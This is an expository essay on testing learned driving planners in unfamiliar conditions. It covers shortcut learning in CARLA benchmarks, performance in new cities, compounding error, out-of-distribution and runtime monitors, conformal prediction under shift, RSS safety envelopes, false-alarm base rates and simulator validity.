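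In another class, a wall stands across the road. Four in five of these walls show a full-size photograph of a road, and the rest are plain brick. Each of the four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. The photograph can't be the whole explanation, because the score of 0 includes the plain brick walls. TransFuser++ also crashed, even though its lidar measures the distance to the wall regardless of the picture.

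The other route in these pairs is the same road with nothing on it. Every obstacle in the training data left room to pass, so the gap compares ordinary driving with a task the models had never had to learn. Unlike the pairs with animals, these pairs don't isolate the effect of an obstacle's unfamiliar look. The result is still serious for anyone who hopes a learned planner will stop when it doesn't know what to do, because the models mostly kept following the lane.

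Groups of pedestrians walking along the road caused a similar failure. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The four models did better when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, losing 7% on average. Most of them also ignored irrelevant objects reasonably well. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases. This increase came partly from the scoring, because SimLingo recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

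Aggregate scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) found that the driving score can rank a model that never stops higher than models that stop correctly. It proposes varying one feature of a situation in steps and reporting the point at which the model fails half the time. The company could vary how much of a pedestrian's body a parked van hides. The result would be more useful for its safety claim than an average over mixed routes, because it would show how much of the body can be hidden before the detector fails half the time.

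### Shortcut learning

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute many of these failures to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but has no necessary connection to it. CARLA's construction sites always had the same warning sign and cones. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, the combined score of TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0. When they removed only the cones, the score of PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0. The rest of the route stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the models had learned to change lanes for a sign or a cone rather than for an obstruction.

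A planner can also use the car's own speed as a shortcut. A car that is braking now will usually still be braking in a second, so the planner can match a recorded human driver quite well without using the camera. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this driving "by inertia". *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites experiments in which severe damage to the camera image barely changed the planned path, while a false speed reading changed it a lot.

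A driving model can score well on some tests without seeing the current traffic. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's live camera input with stored camera data from earlier drives past the same place, which show the road layout but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan, this version scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the version with live cameras. On Bench2Drive, which uses longer closed-loop routes, the driving score fell from 61.0 to 34.7. A company can check its own test suite in the same way, by removing an input that the task should require. If the score hardly changes, the suite isn't testing what its developers think it is.

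Finding a shortcut is easier than removing it. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to train for the lowest error on the worst group of examples instead of the lowest average error. Developers must then label the examples that contain the shortcut, so they must already know about it.

### New cities and an old scoring rule

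Fail2Drive's changes are precise but artificial. In *Shift & Drift* (July 2026), Canevaro, Yu and colleagues used real traffic. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenes for nuPlan, a simulator whose own recordings come from North America and Singapore. They ran five planners on these scenes without retraining them. The planners receive the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the test covers decisions but not perception.

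| Planner | Method | Usual nuPlan set | New cities | Munich | Progress in new cities | Scenes without an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 50% | 89% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 36% | 86% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 39% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 49% | 79% |
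| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 83% | 89% |

Planners that scored 84 to 94 on the usual test set scored between 34 and 73 on unfamiliar roads and situations. The Diffusion Planner's score fell by 76% in Munich, where the scenes contain complex encounters with pedestrians. The rule-based PDM-Closed had few collisions but made only about half as much progress as the recorded drivers.

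Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners fail dangerously and rule-based planners fail cautiously. Their figures support this for the Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner that caused a collision in about one scene in five. The figures don't support it well for PLUTO, another imitation planner, which collided about as rarely as the rule-based PDM-Closed and made even less progress.

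Part of PLUTO's low score also comes from the test, whose main version replays recorded traffic that can't react to the planner. When simulated drivers who do react replaced the recorded ones, PLUTO's score rose from 36.74 to 63.03.

CaRL, which learned by trial and error in the simulator (reinforcement learning), did much better than the rest. Its training reward was similar to the benchmark's score, which may explain some of its lead. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee good driving in unfamiliar places. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained three reinforcement learning agents in one CARLA town, and their average success rates in four other towns were between 5.8% and 14.3%.

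The scoring rule did not transfer to the new cities either. When Canevaro and colleagues scored the recorded human drivers with nuPlan's original thresholds, the drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because the rule counted safe manoeuvres as violations. In a narrow street full of cyclists, a careful driver passes closer to people and sometimes leaves the lane. The researchers therefore loosened several limits, including the minimum time to collision, which they reduced from 1 second to 0.5, and the permitted distance outside the drivable area, which they raised from 0.3 metres to 3.

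These changes were reasonable, but a planner that strays two metres off the road for no good reason may now pass too. A company that enters a new country should run recordings of good human drivers through its test before it tests its own system. If those drivers fail, the planner's score means little until the company corrects the thresholds.

Road layout, crowding and local driving habits changed together in this study, so it can't show which of them worsened the results. Canevaro and colleagues name separating their effects as future work. Anyone fixing a planner would also need paired tests.

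### How small errors add up

Imitation learning trains a planner to copy what human drivers did in the situations those drivers reached. A small steering error puts the car off the human path, where the training data contain fewer examples. Another error is then more likely, and the car can drift further. Canevaro and colleagues credit Ross, Gordon and Bagnell with formalising this problem of compounding error in 2011.

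The effect on a long trip can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose a planner makes T decisions and, as long as it stays in familiar situations, gets each one wrong with probability ε. In the worst case it never recovers, and every decision after the first error is wrong too. A first error at decision t then leads to T − t + 1 wrong decisions, so the expected total is at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

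This limit grows with T². If the planner can recover within k decisions, the limit is εTk, which grows only in proportion to T. For a planner that makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of one in 10,000, the limit without recovery is about two wrong decisions on a 20-second trip and about 200 on a 200-second trip. If the planner can recover within ten decisions, the limits fall to 0.2 and 2.

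Canevaro and colleagues tested recovery by disturbing the car's acceleration and steering. They used disturbances that were independent at every step and persistent ones that pushed in roughly the same direction for about half a second, like a crosswind. At the strongest setting on the usual nuPlan scenes, the Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.87 to 63.40 with the independent disturbance and to 52.90 with the persistent one. In one example, it slid out of its lane into oncoming traffic over several seconds. CaRL, whose training included recovering from its own mistakes, still scored 88.40 and 87.08, respectively.

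The persistent disturbance was weaker than the independent one at any given moment, but it did more harm because its successive pushes added up instead of cancelling out. In the random process used, its typical size is σ/√(2θ), where σ is the noise setting and θ is the rate at which the disturbance dies away. With θ = 2 per second, that is half of σ, while the independent disturbance has the full size σ.

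A test on recordings can miss this problem, because the recording returns the planner to the human path before each decision. Löwens and colleagues saw the difference on another simulator, RealEngine. On single plans, the version of DrivoR without live cameras scored 87.1 and the version with them scored 86.6. In closed loop, the version without cameras scored 72.3 and the version with them scored 88.2. Short routes also leave errors little time to grow, and those in Fail2Drive average 219 metres.

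A common remedy, called DAgger, is to let the planner drive and ask an expert for the right action wherever it ends up. This is difficult with real recordings because the expert is no longer available. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) used a method of this kind to train SimLingo further in simulation. SimLingo's combined score on Fail2Drive's behaviour routes rose from 31.2 to 62.0, but on the routes with irrelevant changes it fell from 86.8 to 80.7. After further training like this, developers therefore need to repeat the tests the model passed before.

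### How far these results carry

A held-out test loses its value once developers start to learn from it. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but a team can still study the failures and change the software around the model. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added driving skills, a lidar-based perception module and a safety filter to SimLingo without changing the model. SimLingo alone succeeded on 67.2% of all Fail2Drive routes, familiar and changed. With the additions, finalized before any work on Fail2Drive, it succeeded on 80.0%. That rose to 92.0% after the team revised the additions using Fail2Drive.

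Only the 80.0% measures how the system handles situations its developers had not worked on. But the later revisions also raised the driving score from 39 to 47 on Longest6, a set of routes the team never used for revisions, so the improvement was not limited to situations the team had worked on. To support a safety claim, a company should keep one set of situations that nobody on the development team has seen, and replace it after each use.

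All the models in these experiments come from published research, and most of the closed-loop results come from CARLA or nuPlan. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and how closely a simulator matches the road has to be established separately. Commercial robotaxis have more sensors and far more training data, and some have an extra layer that checks every planned path. SimLingo's crash into a printed wall is therefore not evidence that a Waymo car would do the same. A low crash rate on ordinary streets doesn't show that the car would stop, either, because those streets have hardly any such walls. To find out, the operator would have to run the paired test on its own system, and test separately whether the runtime monitor raises an alarm.

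## Testing whether monitors and uncertainty estimates work in new conditions

A monitor meant to stop a car in front of a printed wall needs its own tests in conditions its developers did not tune it for.

Most studies evaluate a monitor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. Some studies count unfamiliar scenes as bad cases and others count wrong predictions, and a monitor can be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other.

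### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector, such as SMIRK's safety cage, raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a simple detector for a network that finds runways in camera images. The detector calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. The developers fit a distribution to each of these properties over the training images and mark off the extreme values, for example the outer 1%. The detector rejects a new image if any of its properties falls in the extremes.

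Other detectors check values inside the network. The same study tested a box monitor, which stores the range of values that the network's last layer produced during correct detections and rejects any detection whose values fall outside that range. Neither monitor needs examples of unfamiliar images, which is an advantage, but both rely on the assumption that whatever makes the network fail will also change the quantities they measure.

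The researchers tested this assumption with 2,212 images of runways that were not in the training data. They then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness at three strengths. The monitors had not been fitted to any of these changes. The table shows how many of the network's wrong and right answers each monitor rejected, calculated from the published rates.

| Images | Network wrong | Property monitor rejects (wrong / right answers) | Box monitor rejects (wrong / right answers) |
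|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Weak noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The property monitor detects fog and noise very well, but it rejects the network's right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. In strong fog the network was still right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of them. It also missed most of the errors under medium blur. The box monitor did better on unaltered images, but in strong noise it caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disrupted the internal values it relies on.

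The researchers also combined these two monitors with a check that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range. On unaltered images, the three together rejected 48% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the wrong answers, so the gain is small. The researchers consider the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

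### Forecasting the past

A car can also check whether other road users are moving in unfamiliar ways. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) presents a detector for this, built for models that predict road users' movements. In these models, an encoder turns a road user's past track and the surrounding scene into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into possible future paths.

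The obvious check would be to compare the predicted path with the real one, but the real one is not available yet. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second decoder to predict the second half of the past track from the first half. On the road, the car already knows both halves and can calculate the prediction loss, L_past. The detector's score is

S = ‖∇_h L_past‖₂

where h is the input to the decoder's last layer. The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in h, and a large value should indicate a scene unlike the training data. The original predictor does not change, and the calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

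| Test | What was new or dangerous | AUROC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts dataset | Unseen cities and precipitation | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse dataset | Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse dataset | Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse dataset | High speeds | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Highway simulator | Collision while merging | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Highway simulator | Collision at an intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% |
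| Highway simulator | Collision at a roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% |

In the Shifts test, the new conditions were the cities of Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, along with rain, sleet and snow. The result of 71.0% is a clear improvement on earlier methods, but a familiar scene still received a higher score than a new one in 29% of comparisons. Because the result combines cities and precipitation, it doesn't show which of them the detector recognises. The method seems to work because of the gradient, since the prediction loss alone reached only 51.0%.

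The Argoverse results are less convincing. The researchers removed one kind of manoeuvre from the training data and used it as the unfamiliar case, but these cases often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones. To get the reported scores above 70%, the researchers therefore presumably used a small gradient as the warning sign. Under the usual rule that a large gradient means danger, a score of 71.3% would become 28.7%. An operator can't know which rule to use before seeing examples of the shift. De Vita and colleagues attribute the reversal to unstable training after they removed so much data, and report that these results varied more between runs.

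The speed test is also easier than it sounds. "High" speed meant anything above the median speed in the training data, so a simple speed limit in the software might have worked as well.

The simulator test is closest to what a car needs, because the researchers took the monitor's score one second before a collision. They used 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash. Collisions are far rarer on real roads, so the same monitor is much less useful there, as the base-rate calculation below shows.

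### Whether an unfamiliar input predicts an error

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not catch every error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), using image classifiers with two network designs and 27 kinds of unfamiliar data. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those images.

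Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case when those images showed objects outside the network's categories, because the network also made errors on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered ones, such as blurred or brightened images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a moderate increase in brightness lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so about four in five alarms would have been false if the detector had flagged every brightened image.

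Guérin and colleagues also found that tests on unfamiliar images did not reliably show which of six monitors caught the most errors. They recommend testing monitors directly on the network's errors. This seems right for any safety claim, because detecting snow is useful only if it helps the monitor catch mistakes.

The same problem occurs in driving. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied VAD, a planner that turns camera images into a path. They counted a failure when its path differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average, or hit someone the human driver would have avoided. This happened in 31.4% of 5,119 recorded moments. They then tried to predict the failures in several ways:

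| What the monitor used | AUROC for planning failures |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | 50.0% |
| Novelty of the overhead-view features | 52.6% |
| Planner's internal features, trained on past failures | 84.4% |
| Car's motion, driving command and planned path, trained on past failures | 90.0% |

Novelty was almost useless for predicting the planner's failures. A small network trained on past failures did much better, without access to the planner's internal features. When the researchers discarded the riskiest 20% of moments, the failure rate among the rest fell to 17.1%. Novelty worked better for LaneSegNet, a lane-mapping network, with an AUROC of 72.9%, but a monitor trained on LaneSegNet's outputs reached 82.5%.

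Some of this success comes from recognising difficult manoeuvres rather than individual errors. A monitor given only the driving command (such as "turn left") scored 79.5% at predicting errors in the planner's heading, because those errors are common in turns. Within sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance. The best AUROC for predicting that the car would pass within a metre of someone was only about 70%.

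Advani and colleagues did not test their monitors under distribution shift. A monitor that learns from past failures may not recognise the failures that occur in a new city. They used the nuScenes recordings, which come from Boston and Singapore, so a developer could train the monitor on failures in Boston and test it in Singapore, and should do so before relying on the 90% figure.

### Confidence and ensembles

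Another approach estimates uncertainty from the model's own outputs. Using a single network's confidence score takes the least computation, but wrong predictions can also get high scores. In an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting values and use their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network on the same input several times with different units switched off at random.

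Both methods rely on the answers varying more when the input is unfamiliar. But the networks in an ensemble share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. In the Shifts test above, one of the comparison methods scored 52.8% with a single network and 52.1% with an ensemble of five, so the extra networks did not help it recognise new cities or weather.

Developers also have to check the size of an uncertainty estimate. If a predictor draws an area that should contain a car's future position 95% of the time, they have to count how often it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) did this for an ensemble and for dropout. Both were off target until the researchers used conformal prediction to correct the areas with a separate set of examples. The coverage then came close to 95%.

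### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range around its next prediction. Suppose a company predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds and wants a circle that contains the true position 90% of the time. It sets aside n encounters that it did not use for training. For each one, it measures the distance R between the predicted and the true position. With α as the permitted share of misses, the radius of the circle is

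q = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of R₁, …, Rₙ

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.4 metres, the car draws a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around each new prediction and keeps out of it.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the encounters, including the new one, are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. In general,

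P(true position lies inside the range) ≥ 1 − α

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof, which holds for any model, though a bad model gets a larger circle.

This guarantee is an average over many encounters and many possible calibration sets. The circle might contain 95% of walking adults but only 60% of running children, and coverage from any one calibration set can fall below the target. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeated the procedure 1,000 times on recorded traffic with a target of 90%. With the standard method, the calibration set gave at least 90% coverage in only 55.4% of the runs. A company that will use one calibration set for a year needs a guarantee for that particular set, which is stricter and requires larger circles.

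Very high coverage also needs a lot of data. The rule gives a finite radius only if the number of encounters, n, is at least 1/α − 1, so 99.99% coverage requires at least 9,999 encounters.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

If the cars move to another city, the new encounter no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. The loss of coverage then has a limit. Let P be the distribution of errors during calibration and Q the distribution in use. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The error is at most q" is such an event, so its probability can fall by no more than TV(P, Q):

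coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

Suppose 20% of encounters in the new city are of a kind missing from the calibration data, and the rest are as before. The distance is then at most 0.2, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%. Actual coverage may be higher. If the circle contains the person in 60% of the new encounters, overall coverage is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. But coverage is still only 60% for people in the new encounters, which the average doesn't show.

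A visible change in conditions does not always reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that the bound on lost coverage can use the distribution of prediction errors instead of the full data. If the sky looks different but that distribution stays the same, coverage does not fall.

The bound is hard to use because TV(P, Q) is hard to measure. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, say that estimating it from samples alone is impractical and propose other bounds, one of which needs no correct answers from the new conditions. They tested their method on image collections rather than traffic, and their bounds concern the average loss over all coverage targets, while an operator cares about a single target. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative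 distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. In one of its examples, the total variation bound is too loose to guarantee anything, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports a 90% range.

Some tests of conformal prediction under shift are weaker than they look. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9% on pedestrian scenes outside the model's training data, but it calibrated the ranges on half of the recordings from each new scene and tested them on the other half. The result shows that recalibration works after a move to a new scene, but it gives little evidence of how reliable the ranges would be there before recalibration.

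The same paper also describes a test that used vehicles slower than 5 metres a second for calibration and faster ones for evaluation. Coverage rose to 99.8%, and the paper concludes that a change in speed never reduces coverage. That doesn't follow, because the test covered only a change from slow to fast traffic. Slow traffic was harder to predict, so ranges calibrated on it were too wide for fast traffic. Ranges calibrated on fast traffic would probably be too narrow for slow traffic.

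The car's own behaviour can also cause a shift. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes that a new driving policy takes the vehicle into different situations, which can change the prediction errors. If a company calibrates its circles with a cautious planner and then installs a more assertive one, pedestrians may react differently, so the company should calibrate again.

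One of the two main remedies, for traffic that changes gradually, is to give recent examples more weight. Barber and colleagues weight an example from k steps ago by ρᵏ, with ρ below 1. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Weighting helps little right after a sudden change, because there are no recent examples of the new conditions yet.

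The other remedy is to assume a limit on the shift and enlarge the ranges in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does this for a planner that has to avoid other road users. If the shift, measured by total variation, is at most 0.05, a company that aims for 95% coverage will still get at least 90%. If the shift could be as large as the permitted failure rate, α, the only safe range is infinite. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) likewise notes that the size of the shift, the amount of data and the permitted failure rate restrict one another.

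The guarantee then depends entirely on the assumed limit, which no calculation on the old data can confirm. For predictions of movement, at least, the car's sensors record the actual movement a few seconds later. So before the company relies on the circles in the new city, it can drive there with a safety driver and count how often people leave them.

### Rule-based safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a set of physical limits that the car must respect whatever its learned planner proposes. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For a car that follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

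d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

The speed of the following car is v, and the speed of the car in front is w. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the following car accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time ρ and then brakes at rate b. The following car can still stop in time if the gap is at least d, and it has to brake if the gap becomes smaller than that.

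This is a proof, so it needs no training data, but it holds only if the numbers are right. The example here uses two cars at 72 km/h (20 metres a second), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car in front. These values are illustrative, and the table shows how the gap changes with them.

| Assumption | Required gap |
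|---|---|
| Values above | 22.0 m |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 36.3 m |
| Car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| Following car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| All three changes | 61.5 m |

If the company assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² but it brakes at 10, a following car that keeps exactly the gap the rule requires is five metres too close and hits the car in front at about 28 km/h. The software would report no violation before the braking began. The company could avoid this by using the most pessimistic values everywhere, but these require a gap of 61.5 metres. Other drivers will move into a gap that long, and the car then has to slow down again to restore it.

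Testing an envelope in new conditions therefore means measuring its parameters there. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, and a city may have more vehicles that can stop very quickly. The company should look at the hardest braking it can find, not the average. By the 3/N rule, if none of 3,000 representative emergency stops exceeds 8 m/s², the true share of stops above that level is probably below 0.1%. The company should record the parameters in the assumption register.

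The formula also depends on accurate perception. In the Cruise bus collision, a rule about the gap would have used the same wrong position for the rear of the bus. The calculation also omits any pedestrian the sensors miss. A system that uses an envelope to protect people from bad plans therefore needs a separate safeguard against bad measurements.

### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

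Suppose a danger is present in one second out of every 10,000, or about once in 2.8 hours of driving. A monitor detects 95% of dangerous seconds and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. In 10,000 seconds it produces

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms

That is about 500 false alarms for each danger, or 526 for each true alarm. The car would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds, and anyone who had to respond would soon ignore the alarms.

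The permitted rate follows from the same calculation. Let π be the share of dangerous seconds, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. To have at most k false alarms for each true one, the monitor needs

f ≤ kπd / (1 − π)

If we allow one false alarm per true alarm, f can be at most 0.0095%, about 1/500 of the 5% above. If we allow ten, f can be at most 0.095%. A better detection rate hardly helps, since raising d from 95% to 100% raises the first limit only to 0.01%.

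AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false-alarm rates. If the scores of safe and dangerous moments both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 71% detects about 19% of dangers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 0.2% at a rate of 0.01%. A monitor with an AUROC of 96% detects about 80% and 11% at those two rates. Real scores will not follow these distributions exactly, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless on the road. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, makes a similar point and calls for tests of false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

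Developers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before the car responds. With the 5% monitor, three false alarms in a row will happen more often than the 0.0125% expected if errors in successive seconds were independent, because a strange shadow that confuses the monitor now will usually still be there a second later. Waiting also delays the response, and at 50 km/h the car travels another 14 metres every second.

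Some monitors are designed to warn earlier by predicting safety violations directly. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, forecast violations for a simulated car and a taxiing aircraft. This approach can also avoid alarms about harmless errors. In one of Sharifi's examples, a car mistakes an animal for a pedestrian but still correctly stops.

### Stopping, slowing or asking a human

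The number of false alarms a company can accept depends on what the car does in response. The table compares three responses for the 5% monitor, which gives 180 false alarms an hour, and for a monitor that meets the earlier claim of at most one false alarm in ten hours. The durations are assumptions.

| Response to each alarm | Cost at 180 an hour | Cost at one in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow from 50 to 30 km/h for 5 seconds | 6 minutes lost per hour | 0.2 seconds lost per hour |
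| Stop for 30 seconds | The car hardly moves | 3 seconds lost per hour |
| Ask a remote operator for 30 seconds | 1.5 operators per car | 1 operator per 1,200 cars |

Slowing down is easy and useful. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing doesn't remove the danger, though, and a car that keeps slowing for no visible reason may provoke risky overtaking.

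Stopping gives more protection against an obstacle ahead, but it can create problems more serious than lost time. A sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, and stopped robotaxis have already blocked emergency vehicles. Some vehicles cannot stop at all. An aircraft on its landing approach, for example, needs another source of guidance or has to break off the landing.

A remote operator can understand situations that the car can't, such as a photograph of a road on a wall, but can rarely help in an emergency. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. The car therefore has to slow down or stop first, and the operator can then decide how it should continue.

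A response is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that the alarm is true, H is the harm the response would prevent, and C is the harm or disruption caused by responding to a false alarm. C is low for slowing, so the vehicle can start to slow at a low alarm threshold, but an emergency stop needs a much higher one. It makes sense to give the monitor two thresholds and test each with its own response.

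In the earlier pedestrian example, the detector misses one pedestrian every 10,000 km, or about every 333 hours at an average of 30 km/h. If the monitor catches 90% of these misses and gives one false alarm every ten hours, it gives about 37 false alarms for each pedestrian it catches. If the car only slows down each time, those alarms add about 74 seconds of delay in total, which is a short delay for a warning that may save someone's life. If the car makes an emergency stop each time, the 37 sudden stops endanger the people behind it, and the company would have to show that they cause less harm than missing the pedestrian would.

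## Testing in simulation and checking the simulator

Whether 37 sudden stops do more harm than one missed pedestrian depends on how the drivers behind react. The company can't test this by braking hard in front of real drivers, so it needs a simulation. It can choose between several procedures, some of which would give the wrong answer.

| Procedure | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Testing detectors and monitors on real sensor data | Other road users don't react |
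| Reactive traffic simulation | Merging, giving way, hard braking, whole trips | Results depend on the model of human drivers |
| Generated sensor data | Testing perception and driving together | The images can differ from real ones in ways that matter to a network |
| Adversarial search | Finding faults to repair | Gives no crash rate |
| Rare-event sampling | Estimating a crash rate before release | Repeats every error in the traffic model |

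### Replay and reactive traffic

Suppose in a replay the company's car is travelling at 50 km/h with another car 20 metres behind, and the monitor triggers an emergency stop at 6 m/s². Nobody braked in the recording, so the car behind carries on at 50 km/h and hits the company's car after 2.6 seconds. A real driver who reacted within one second and braked equally hard would stop about six metres behind it. Replay would therefore make emergency stops look far more dangerous than they are.

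Replay can also hide a danger. If a van slowed down in the recording to let the car merge, it will slow down again even if a new planner cuts in late and without signalling. The recorded camera images also become wrong when the new planner takes a different path, because they show the road from where the car was during the recording.

Replay is still the best choice when the software under test doesn't change the car's path. For example, the company can count a monitor's false alarms by running it on recordings, which contain real people and real sensor noise. Replay can also give a simulation a realistic start. *Sim2Val* (2025) reran events from road tests by replaying two seconds of the log and then simulating the next eight in closed loop.

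In a reactive simulation, a model of human drivers controls the surrounding traffic. In the emergency stop, the driver behind now brakes too, and the cars collide only if that driver takes longer than 1.44 seconds to react (20 metres divided by 13.9 metres a second). The result depends almost entirely on how many simulated drivers are that slow. Recordings contain few such drivers, so this part of the model is based on the least data.

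Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, showed how much this can matter. They trained a network to predict a driver's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation, and had the simulator add a random deviation to each prediction. Many driver models draw these deviations from a normal distribution, which makes large ones extremely rare. Chen and colleagues used a distribution with more large deviations, in which the probability of exceeding s standard deviations is

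(1 + s/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0

With the values fitted for acceleration at one German motorway site (a = 2.21, k = −0.223), about one deviation in 200 exceeds five standard deviations, compared with one in 1.7 million in a normal distribution.

With normally distributed deviations, the simulator produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles of human driving. At the real rate of about two per million miles, there should have been about 70. With the new distribution, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles, which Chen and colleagues found statistically consistent with the real one. This agreement is weak evidence for the new distribution, much weaker than the evidence against the normal one. The reported test statistic suggests that the simulated rate is based on about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, which is compatible with an underlying simulated rate anywhere from 0.8 to 8 per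 million.

### Generated sensor data and world models

A simulator can give a planner a list of object positions, but it must give a camera-based system images. Game-engine simulators render these images from hand-built 3D models. Newer tools reconstruct a real street from camera recordings and can then render it from positions the recording car never occupied.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared the two approaches by running the same driving system on a real course, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with reconstructed images. The system failed every run in the ordinary simulator but completed every run with the reconstructed images, where its path was also closer to the one it drove on the real course. The paper calls these results preliminary, but they show that a system can fail a test because of the simulator's graphics.

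A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will show next, given what the car does. A developer can use it to generate a street in heavy snow or a cow on a motorway without building either scene. The network generates both the appearance of the scene and the behaviour of the people in it, so a failed test can be hard to interpret. The car may have made a mistake, or the world model may have made a cyclist disappear for half a second.

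World models learn from recordings, so they may be least accurate for the rare events that developers most want to test. They may also have the same gaps as the driving software, which could happen with Waymo's Simulator and Driver.

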